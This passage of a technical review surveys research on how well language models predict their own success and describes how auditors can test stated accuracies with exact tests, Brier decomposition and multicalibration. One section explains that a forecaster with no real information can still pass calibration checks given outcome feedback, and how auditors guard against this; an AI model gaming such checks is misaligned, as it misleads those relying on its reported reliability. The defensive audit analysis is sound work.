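Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences of nine contracts and kept the earlier contracts and results in the prompt so that models could learn. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their discrimination improved only slightly.

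The models' stated probabilities of success improved less than their decisions. Every model's average stayed above 50%, even though the prompt contained a record of repeated failures, so someone who relied on these numbers alone would still have been too optimistic. Many large models declined far more contracts after only a small drop in their stated chances, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion.

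### Confidence during long tasks

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's estimate improves as it works on a task. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 500 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, one of which failed to run. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or a test, and after each call they stated their chance of eventually succeeding.

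All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated successes from failures early on, but it also climbed, more slowly, on tasks they failed. Discrimination improved in most of the OpenAI models as they worked. Reasoning models, which could use their hidden reasoning in this experiment, did no better than the others.

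*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of long tasks with models including Qwen3.5-122B. Halfway through a task, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.463, almost exactly the gap between those two averages. The ECE would have been larger than the gap if confidence had been too low in some bins and too high in others, so it was too high at practically every level. Confidence at the final step was better calibrated but still much too high.

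### Open mathematical conjectures

The newest result for a frontier model comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each on 12 August 2026 and worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions by 12 August and five with faulty formulations. The model settled nine of the remaining 87.

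| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 (10%) |

The stated probabilities imply about 54 successes. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 50% every time. Stating the actual success rate of 10.3% every time would have scored 0.09, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

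The order of the model's estimates was more useful than their values. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a 75% chance or better, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. One argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the real interval should be wider.

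The way the model chose the conjectures probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if its errors cancelled out across all open conjectures, it would look overconfident on a list of its own highest estimates, because the conjectures it overrates are more likely to make the list. The 51-percentage-point gap might not apply to conjectures that somebody else picks, but it does apply when a mathematician asks the model which problems it can solve.

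There was also no fixed limit on the effort that could go into a success. The request for the list specified one or two focused sessions, but the later work used many tools and parallel copies of the model. Khaitan and colleagues call the results exploratory for this reason. If the success rate within one or two sessions were lower, the overconfidence would be greater.

### Rating skill at a kind of task

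In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict how well they will do on a specific task. They converted rows from 31 datasets into text and asked models to predict an outcome for each row, such as whether a person had diabetes or a flight would be late. They scored the predictions on each task by AUROC, which measures how well the predictions separate, for example, people with diabetes from people without it. Separately, they described the task to the model and asked it to predict its own AUROC or to rate its confidence, either from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1.

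None of these self-ratings correlated with success for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. GPT-4o's did, but the spread (standard deviation) of its predictions across a task's rows was a simpler and better signal. Calculating this spread doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A model that gives nearly everyone the same risk probably isn't distinguishing between people. The spread explained 61% of the variation in GPT-4o's success between tasks and 27% of the variation in Llama's.

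A condition may also have to be narrow for a stated accuracy to be useful. The researchers created another 285 tasks from the same datasets by changing which column was to be predicted, such as a person's age instead of their income. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in success was between tasks on the same dataset rather than between datasets. A claim about accuracy on "census data" would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on any particular question, even if somebody had checked the claim on other questions from the same census.

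An evaluator can also get a model's predicted success rate on one kind of task by averaging the confidence it states before attempting each of many such items. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) provides the data for this on two benchmarks of command-line tasks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones. It covers GLM-5.2, a leading open-weights model, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The average stated chances of success below are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

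| | TBLite: stated / actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: stated / actual |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

All three models were overconfident, by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points on TBLite and by 15, 24 and 41 on Terminal-Bench, the harder benchmark. But their stated chances of success fell almost as much as their success rates between the two. If engineers had measured Tmax-9B's overconfidence on TBLite and subtracted it from the model's stated chances on Terminal-Bench, their estimate of its success rate would have been only 2 points too high. The two benchmarks contain similar kinds of work, so the same correction might fail on different work, such as tax questions.

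The averages hide large errors on individual tasks. For one authentication task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both stated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21. Stating its overall success rate of 73% for every task would have given a slightly better score, 0.20 or lower, so a one-row table of past results would have predicted its success better than the model did.

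After-the-fact confidence had problems too. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, but only one was.

### Asking about effort and ability

Asking a model how confident it is may be less useful than asking it other questions. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort and ability. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence ratings did. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Ratings of feelings, such as how pleasant the task was, added little.

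For commercial models, the best scale beat confidence by 10.1 percentage points of AUROC on standard tasks and 6.7 points on hard ones. For open models, the gains were 8.4 and 8.9 points. These gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best of the seven scales for each model. But effort was the best scale so often that luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

These ratings came after the answers, so they don't show whether a model can judge its chances beforehand. In a separate test on the hard tasks, models could decline questions. In some cases, they first considered their confidence, their effort, or confidence, effort and ability together. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

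| | Must answer all | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

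Considering effort helped Claude a good deal, made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 mini and slightly hurt Llama. Gemini's ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it declined very few of those questions. A model can therefore produce a useful self-rating without acting on it.

An effort rating also doesn't tell a user how likely the model is to succeed. A model that rates a task "7 out of 10" for effort might succeed 80% of the time or 30%. Converting the rating into an accuracy claim requires a record of how often the model succeeded when it gave that rating.

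### Training a model to assess itself

Developers can also train a model to judge its chances of success better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 and OLMo2 models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

The training needs a label for each question showing whether the model can solve it, so the researchers had the original model attempt each question five times. They labelled a maths question "solve" if at least one answer was correct. For science questions, they required at least three correct answers because the questions were multiple choice. Guessing among ten options would get at least one of five attempts right 41% of the time, but three or more less than 1% of the time.

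The maths label overstates accuracy in another way. A question the model gets right only one time in five still has a 67% chance of being labelled "solve". So a model could predict these labels perfectly and still be wrong about its chance of success on a single attempt.

The researchers then compared two kinds of training. In *supervised training*, the model learned to reproduce a target text, either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. The explanation came from the model itself or from a stronger "teacher" model. In *reinforcement training*, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and got a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

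Training changes the model whose abilities the labels describe. A model could learn the old labels perfectly while losing the ability to solve the questions, and its self-assessment would then be wrong. The researchers therefore ran five new attempts per question on each trained model and judged its decisions against the new results. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on maths:

| Training | Quality of decisions | Maths performance retained |
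|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.41 | 13% |
| Supervised, own explanation | 0.65 | 95% |
| Supervised, teacher's explanation | 0.64 | 96% |
| Reinforcement | 0.80 | 101% |

The quality score (macro F1) averages a score for "solve" decisions and a score for "delegate" decisions, so a model can't do well by always making the same choice. Training on labels alone destroyed most of this model's maths ability. Comparing its decisions with the original labels would have hidden the damage, because it had been trained to reproduce those labels.

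Reinforcement training usually gave the best decisions, but on science the largest model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.57 after reinforcement training and 0.61 after supervised training with its own explanations. Several methods often protected the model's abilities during supervised training, but its decisions were still worse than after reinforcement training.

Even a correct overall success rate can accompany poor decisions. After training with the teacher's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions, and it could in fact solve 81.8%. As a conditional claim about maths questions, this is almost perfect. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. For every 1,000 questions, these figures imply:

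| | Could solve | Couldn't solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to solve | 716 | 108 | 824 |
| Chose to delegate | 102 | 74 | 176 |
| Total | 818 | 182 | 1,000 |

The two kinds of error almost cancel out in the total. The model could have solved more than half of the questions it delegated. If it had attempted every question, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right, so its judgement made matters worse. With reinforcement training, 87.8% of its decisions were right.

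Similarly, overall accuracy can hide changes in which questions the model can solve. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. It lost the correct answer on 3.56% of questions and gained it on 3.61%, so its average accuracy barely changed. Yang and colleagues compared the labels question by question before and after reinforcement training and found that 4.5% had changed. Repeating the five attempts on an unchanged model would change an expected 5.4%, so they found no sign that the training had altered which questions the model could solve.

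The learned judgement carried over to some new conditions. On a maths benchmark that the researchers had kept out of training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 91% of the easiest questions and 6% of the hardest. The judgement also helped when Qwen3-4B could pass questions to a much larger model. On its own, Qwen3-4B got 69% of maths questions right, and the larger model got 86%. Together they got 80% when Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass on, compared with 72% when the same number were chosen at random.

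Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to state a probability instead of a yes-or-no decision. Qwen2.5-7B worked through multi-step tasks in three simulated settings: household chores (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At each step it stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. If Y is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the part of the reward for calibration was

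reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the Brier score for a single case, so it too favours stating the true chance of success. On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC in all three settings:

| | Before training | After training | Step number and text length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

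Such gains should be read with caution, as the last column shows. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output beat the trained model in two of the three settings, probably because long attempts often fail. But the trained model had learned more than these two clues, since its AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81 after Hathidara statistically removed their effect, compared with about 0.5 before training.

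Further training on live household tasks cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, its estimates distinguished the tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

### Whether the report is about the model itself

The step-counting formula predicted success without any access to the model's confidence. A model's own report might also rest on clues available to anyone. Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for knowledge of one's own state that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that only seemed to have it. The model appeared able to identify its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But in later tests, a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the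 real setting, because it was judging the style of the text, as any reader could.

One way to test a model's predictions of its own accuracy is to have a different model predict the same results. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted them about as well, at 78.2%. When they also saw the model's answer, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

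This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model's predictions. Comparing AUROC would show more clearly whether one predictor had information that the other lacked.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. On MMLU, this "generalized correctness model" beat Llama3-70B's own confidence by 0.265 in AUROC. It was also better calibrated than Qwen3-32B's own confidence, with an ECE of 0.029 instead of 0.073, even though its training included no results from that model. Some of this advantage comes from training, since the larger models' confidence had none. Still, the results show that a separate model trained on past results can predict a model's accuracy better than the model itself does. The correctness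 model transferred less well to new datasets, where it needed some labelled results to correct its calibration.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argued in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. Models of similar size tend to get the same questions right. In the paper's tests, pairs of models agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A predictor based on one model can do well on another simply because their successes overlap.

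To remove this overlap, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained simple classifiers called *probes* to predict success from each model's internal signals. On factual questions, a model's own signals predicted its success better than another model's signals did, by about 5%. On maths questions, its own signals were no better. One explanation is that models differ in which facts they have stored, whereas any model can detect how difficult a maths problem is by reading it. But the probes read internal signals, so the result doesn't show that a model would use this information when asked for its confidence.

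Research is also divided on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each predicted the other's behaviour just as accurately as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, including stronger ones.

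Another test is to compare the model's report with a general difficulty rating. Many models do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so a model that always claims this about itself may look self-aware without knowing anything specific to itself. Yang and colleagues ran this test on 722 coding problems. They had the trained Qwen models and an unrelated model, OLMoE, attempt each problem 32 times, and used OLMoE's success rate as the difficulty rating.

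The Qwen models' decisions still correlated with their own success rates (0.22 to 0.32) among problems that were equally hard for OLMoE. The decisions had almost no correlation with OLMoE's success rate (0.04 to 0.09) among problems that were equally hard for the Qwen model making them. They also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher on macro F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems based on OLMoE's results. This suggests that the Qwen models had learned something about their own abilities. But OLMoE is only one comparison, and a model more like Qwen might have predicted Qwen's results better.

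The researchers also checked whether the models had learned only to recognise the source of a question. The maths questions came from three benchmarks of different difficulty, so a model could do fairly well by solving everything from the easiest and delegating everything from the hardest. When the researchers shuffled the models' decisions within each benchmark, macro F1 fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. The models could therefore, to some extent, tell solvable from unsolvable questions within a single benchmark.

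Finally, they swapped self-assessments between models of different sizes. Qwen3-1.7B's own self-assessment matched its overall success rate to within 0.3 percentage points, while the self-assessment of the stronger Qwen3-8B overstated Qwen3-1.7B's success rate by 11 points. The difference was smaller across all pairings, with an average error of 4.9 points when models were paired with their own self-assessments and 7.2 points when they were paired with another model's.

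## Testing whether the stated accuracies are calibrated

An auditor can test a stated accuracy using only the stated numbers and the outcomes, without knowing whether it came from a table of past results, a second model or a language model's own estimate. For example, a pedestrian detector might always state 90% when its true accuracy is 95% by day and 70% at night. If 80% of its cases occur by day, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so its claim is calibrated on average. But the claim is 5 percentage points too low by day and 20 too high at night.

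An audit that can find this error has five steps:

1. Record the claims before testing.
2. Draw fresh cases in each condition.
3. Compare each claim with the outcomes, using an exact test.
4. Allow for the number of conditions.
5. Score the stated probabilities against simple baselines.

### Recording the claims and drawing the cases

Before the test, the manufacturer gives the auditor its claims, the conditions and the software version in writing. Otherwise it could later replace 90% with whatever accuracy the night cases showed, and the match wouldn't show that the original claim was right. The auditor also fixes the number of cases and the rule for rejecting a claim in advance. An auditor who can stop whenever the results look bad enough will reject too many correct claims, because most long tests include an unlucky run.

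The cases have to be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to train the detector, recalibrate its confidence or choose the conditions. The auditor also needs enough of them in each condition, because a random 50 cases from the road would include only about 10 at night.

In the worked example, the auditor tests 400 day cases and 100 night cases, the same mix as on the road. The detector gets 380 right by day and 70 at night. That makes 450 out of 500, or 90%, so an auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong.

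### Comparing a claim with its outcomes

The exact test asks how often a true claim would produce a result at least this bad. If the detector really succeeds with probability p, the chance of k or fewer successes in n independent cases is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j cases succeed. Suppose the auditor had tested only 10 night cases and the detector got seven right. If 90% were true, the chances of eight, nine and ten successes would be 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which leaves 0.07 for seven or fewer. With the usual limit of 0.05, the auditor can't reject the claim, although it is 20 points too high.

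With 70 successes in 100 night cases, the observed rate is still 70%, but a system that was 90% accurate at night would have only about a 1 in 40 million chance of getting 70 or fewer right, so the claim of 90% accuracy at night is false.

The central limit theorem approximation is no more reliable here than it was for intervals. If a system claims 90% accuracy and succeeds in seven of 10 trials, the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.02 instead of 0.07. With a cutoff of 0.05, it would reject 7% of correct claims of 90% accuracy in 10-trial tests.

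The table shows how many failures would lead the auditor to reject a claim of 90% accuracy, using a limit of 0.025, and how often the auditor would reject it if the true accuracy were 70% or 85%.

| Night cases | Failures needed to reject | Chance of rejecting if accuracy is 70% | Chance of rejecting if accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 5% |
| 30 | 8 | 72% | 7% |
| 50 | 10 | 96% | 21% |
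| 100 | 17 | 99.9% | 33% |

A test of 50 cases will usually detect an overstatement of 20 points, but a test of 100 will miss an overstatement of 5 points two times in three, so a claim that passes may still be miscalibrated. Seven successes in 10 are consistent with any accuracy from 35% to 93%. The auditor needs around 200 cases to confirm a claim of 90% to within about 5 points, since 180 successes in 200 give an interval of 85% to 94%. These figures assume that the cases are independent, so the auditor needs more if many of them come from the same night.

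### Allowing for the number of conditions

The worked example has two conditions, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each test from 0.05 to the 0.025 used in the table. The manufacturer's claim about accuracy at night still fails by a wide margin.

If understating accuracy also counts as an error, there are four tests and the limit for each is 0.0125. The daytime claim then fails too, because a detector with a true accuracy of 90% would get 380 or more right out of 400 only about one time in 5,000. Understating accuracy is less dangerous than overstating it, but it could lead someone to switch off a detector that works well.

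Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a false claim harder to accept when a manufacturer tests its own claims, but harder to reject in an audit that assumes each claim is true until the outcomes contradict it. With 36 conditions and 10 cases in each, the auditor could reject a claim of 90% accuracy only if the detector failed at least six cases, and a detector with a true accuracy of 70% would fail that often only 5% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore pass because the auditor tested too few cases. The auditor should set a minimum number of cases for each condition and report any condition that falls short as untested.

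### Scoring against simple baselines

The audit also compares the stated probabilities with those from simpler methods, because an honest claim can still be uninformative. When the detector states 90%, its squared error is 0.01 for a success and 0.81 for a failure. This error averages 0.05 by day and 0.25 at night, so the detector's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.090. A system with the same successes and failures that stated 95% by day and 70% at night would have a better score of 0.080.

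In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts, which explain the difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the cases by stated probability. Let p_k be the probability stated in group k, o_k the success rate in that group, n_k / n the group's share of all cases, and o the overall success rate. Then

reliability = Σ (n_k / n) · (p_k − o_k)²

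resolution = Σ (n_k / n) · (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o · (1 − o)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for any two systems that state probabilities for the same cases.

| Stated accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
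|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 95% by day, 70% at night | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 98% by day, 90% at night | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The first two systems have perfect reliability, and the second scores better only because it separates day from night. Its resolution is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90)² = 0.010. If the auditor grouped the cases by condition instead of by stated probability, the same 0.010 would count as miscalibration in the first system.

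The third system overstates its accuracy in both conditions, but its Brier score is slightly better than that of the detector that always states 90%. An auditor who used only the Brier score would prefer the third system, even though its night claim is just as wrong. The exact tests and the Brier score therefore detect different faults.

Two baselines are usually enough to start with. One always gives the overall success rate, and the other gives the success rate for the current condition. Both should take their rates from earlier records, because a baseline fitted to the audit's own cases has an unfair advantage. Forecasters often report improvement over a baseline as a *skill score*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the baseline's. The system that states 95% and 70% has a skill of 1 − 0.080/0.090 = 11% against the first baseline and zero against the second, which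 gives the same rates as the system. A second model that predicts failures is worth adding only if it scores below 0.080.

These differences are small enough for luck to matter. With 500 independent cases, the difference of 0.010 has a margin of error of about ±0.0075, so the system with the better score is probably the better one. With 100 cases, the margin is about ±0.017, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

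### Becoming calibrated without knowing the subject

Calibration on its own is weak evidence that a system understands its task. According to *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008), Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) and later work show that a forecaster with no prior knowledge can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, as long as it chooses its forecasts partly at random.

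The random element is necessary because an adversary who knows a forecaster's fixed rule can always make its forecasts miscalibrated. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives a simple strategy in which the adversary prevents the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more and makes it happen whenever the forecast is lower. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with proving that no fixed rule can be calibrated on every sequence.

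A version that Foster published in 1999 chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose the forecaster can state only 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and each value stands for a range of 10 points. It records how often success followed each value. If the success rate for one value lies within that value's range, the forecaster states that value. Otherwise it picks randomly between two neighbours, such as 65% and 75%, where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. Such a pair must exist, because the success rate can't be below 0% or above 100%.

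Suppose there have been more successes than a 70% rate would give after forecasts of 65%, and fewer after forecasts of 75%, with the total excess equal to the total shortfall. The forecaster flips a coin to choose between 65% and 75% for the next case. If the case succeeds, the flip is equally likely to have increased the excess or reduced the shortfall, by the same amount. If it fails, the flip is equally likely to have reduced the excess or increased the shortfall. These changes cancel on average, whatever the outcome. When the excess and shortfall are unequal, the forecaster weights the coin to keep this balance. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), the calibration error of such methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, apart from a small tolerance.

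Because this forecaster uses no input from the road, a car could use it to report well-calibrated chances of detecting pedestrians without a working camera, as long as the forecaster received feedback after each case on whether the detector had succeeded. With a clock, the car could run one copy for the day and another for the night, and its forecasts could become calibrated in both conditions.

The auditor can guard against this forecaster in two ways. The first is to collect all its probabilities before revealing any outcomes, because it needs feedback after every case to adapt. The second is to compare it with a table of past results. Even with feedback, the forecaster can't distinguish easy night cases from hard ones, so in the long run it does no better than the table. A system that predicts new cases better than the table must be using information about them that the table lacks.

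### Calibration error in small samples

Many researchers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of testing each claim separately. ECE counts every gap between stated and measured accuracy as positive, so chance variation raises it. If a perfectly calibrated system states 90% accuracy for two bins but by chance gets 93% right in one and 87% in the other, the two gaps add up instead of cancelling.

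In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by simulation. They took the pattern of confidence scores from an image classifier and generated outcomes that matched those scores exactly, so the true calibration error was zero. With samples of 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, ECE was still consistently large over a million simulations.

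The bias can make a rarely tested condition look badly calibrated. For example, suppose a system is perfectly calibrated and its stated probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If its cases are sorted into bins 10 points wide, its expected ECE is about 0.005 with 20,000 day cases but about 0.05 with 200 night cases. An engineer who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the system's confidence was ten times less reliable at night.

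ECE can also be too low, because overstatements and understatements within a bin cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses this *binning bias* separately from the statistical bias due to small samples. Using more bins reduces binning bias but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases statistical bias.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave more accurate results than bins of equal width. They recommend two estimators. The first estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it, which works better for well-calibrated models. The second uses as many bins as possible while the observed success rate still rises from each bin to the next, which works better for badly calibrated models. Engineers choosing among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers would have picked the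 best method only three times using ordinary ECE, but seven times using the second estimator.

*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a correction on some of the cases and measuring how much it improves the predictions on others. A poorly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so the estimate tends to understate the calibration error. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate for an auditor who wants to avoid accusing an honest manufacturer.

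Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, consider the flaws of ECE irreparable and don't use bins. They sort the cases by stated probability and keep a running total of outcomes minus stated probabilities. Their measure for a group is the largest net surplus or shortfall over any consecutive cases in the list, divided by the number of cases. They compare this with the chance variation expected if the group were perfectly calibrated, and report the worst group.

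The comparison with chance matters because there are several ways to decide which condition is worst. Suppose the auditor adds 10 fog cases to the worked example and the detector gets seven right. The table treats all the cases in a condition as one stretch because they share a stated probability of 90%.

| Condition | Right | Gap | Gap × share of cases | Gap ÷ expected chance variation | Exact probability |
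|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 380 of 400 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 3.3 | 0.0002 |
| Night | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.039 | 6.7 | 0.00000002 |
| Fog | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 2.1 | 0.07 |

Multiplying each condition's gap by its share of cases almost hides the gap in fog. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns of this problem and reports the ECE of the worst group, which gives fog the same weight as night. But when an auditor checks many small groups, one of them may have the worst ECE just by chance. The measure used by Guy and colleagues ranks night first, because the evidence of a gap is strongest there. In their experiments, leaving out the allowance for chance made the results noisy.

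The detector may still be unsafe in fog even though fog ranks low on that measure. The gap could well be as large as at night, so the auditor should collect more foggy cases.

### Multicalibration and its correction algorithm

A case can belong to several conditions at once, such as "night", "rain" and "unlit road". Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defined *multicalibration* as a standard for this situation. They wanted to prevent algorithms from discriminating against people, for example by giving every member of a group the same low chance of repaying a loan even when some were likely to repay. The definition applies equally to driving conditions.

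A system is *α-multicalibrated* on a list of groups if, in every group, the cases for which it states any given probability v have an average true chance of success within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of the cases in each group. With α = 0.02 and the groups "day" and "night", the detector that always states 90% fails, and the system that states 95% and 70% passes.

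Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects a system until it meets the definition:

1. Start with any stated probabilities. (The published version starts with one-half for every case.)
2. Look for a group and a stated probability where the average stated probability and the success rate differ by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the stated probability of all those cases by the difference.
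4. Repeat until no such group remains.

Suppose it rains in a fifth of the day cases and a fifth of the night cases, the listed groups are "day", "night" and "rain", and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The first row of the table gives the detector's true accuracy, and the other rows give its stated accuracy after each correction.

| | Dry day | Wet day | Dry night | Wet night | Brier score |
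|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 96% | 91% | 75% | 50% | |
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.0900 |
| After correcting "day" | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 0.0880 |
| After correcting "night" | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | 0.0800 |
| After correcting "rain" | 95% | 91% | 70% | 50% | 0.0781 |
| After correcting "night" again | 95% | 91% | 75% | 50% | 0.0777 |

Correcting the wet nights showed that 70% was too low for the dry ones, so the algorithm returns to "night". It then stops because the only remaining error is 1 point on dry days.

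Each correction improves the Brier score by lowering it by the share of cases corrected times the square of the shift. Every correction above the tolerance therefore improves the score by at least a minimum amount, and because the total possible improvement is limited, the algorithm must stop. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this argument to show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and that any large change it makes to a system's predictions improves them.

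In the example, the algorithm also corrected wet nights, a combination that nobody had listed. The definition doesn't guarantee this. The detector could be right 90% of the time on dry days and wet nights but 70% on wet days and dry nights. If the four combinations were equally common, stating 80% every time would be perfectly calibrated for "day", "night", "rain" and "dry", but 10 points off in every combination. Engineers who want a guarantee for a combination have to list it.

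In the paper's upper bound, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 36 groups to 504 raises it by about 74%. Halving α raises the bound 45-fold, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it. A list of 504 narrow conditions would require many cases mainly because its smallest groups would be so small.

The calculation is also difficult because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones. If engineers check every new version on the same cases, their corrections will gradually fit chance patterns in those cases. Collecting fresh cases after every correction would solve this, but would require far more cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead have the algorithm submit a guess for each group. If the guess is close enough, the algorithm is told only that it passed. If the guess is clearly wrong, the algorithm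 receives the measured value with some random noise added. An auditor who lets a manufacturer fix its claims and try again faces the same problem, and could likewise reveal as little as possible about the test cases.

### Whether corrections help in practice

Recent experiments have found the same kind of error in language models as in the day-and-night example. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every stated probability would worsen the errors on the easiest tasks.

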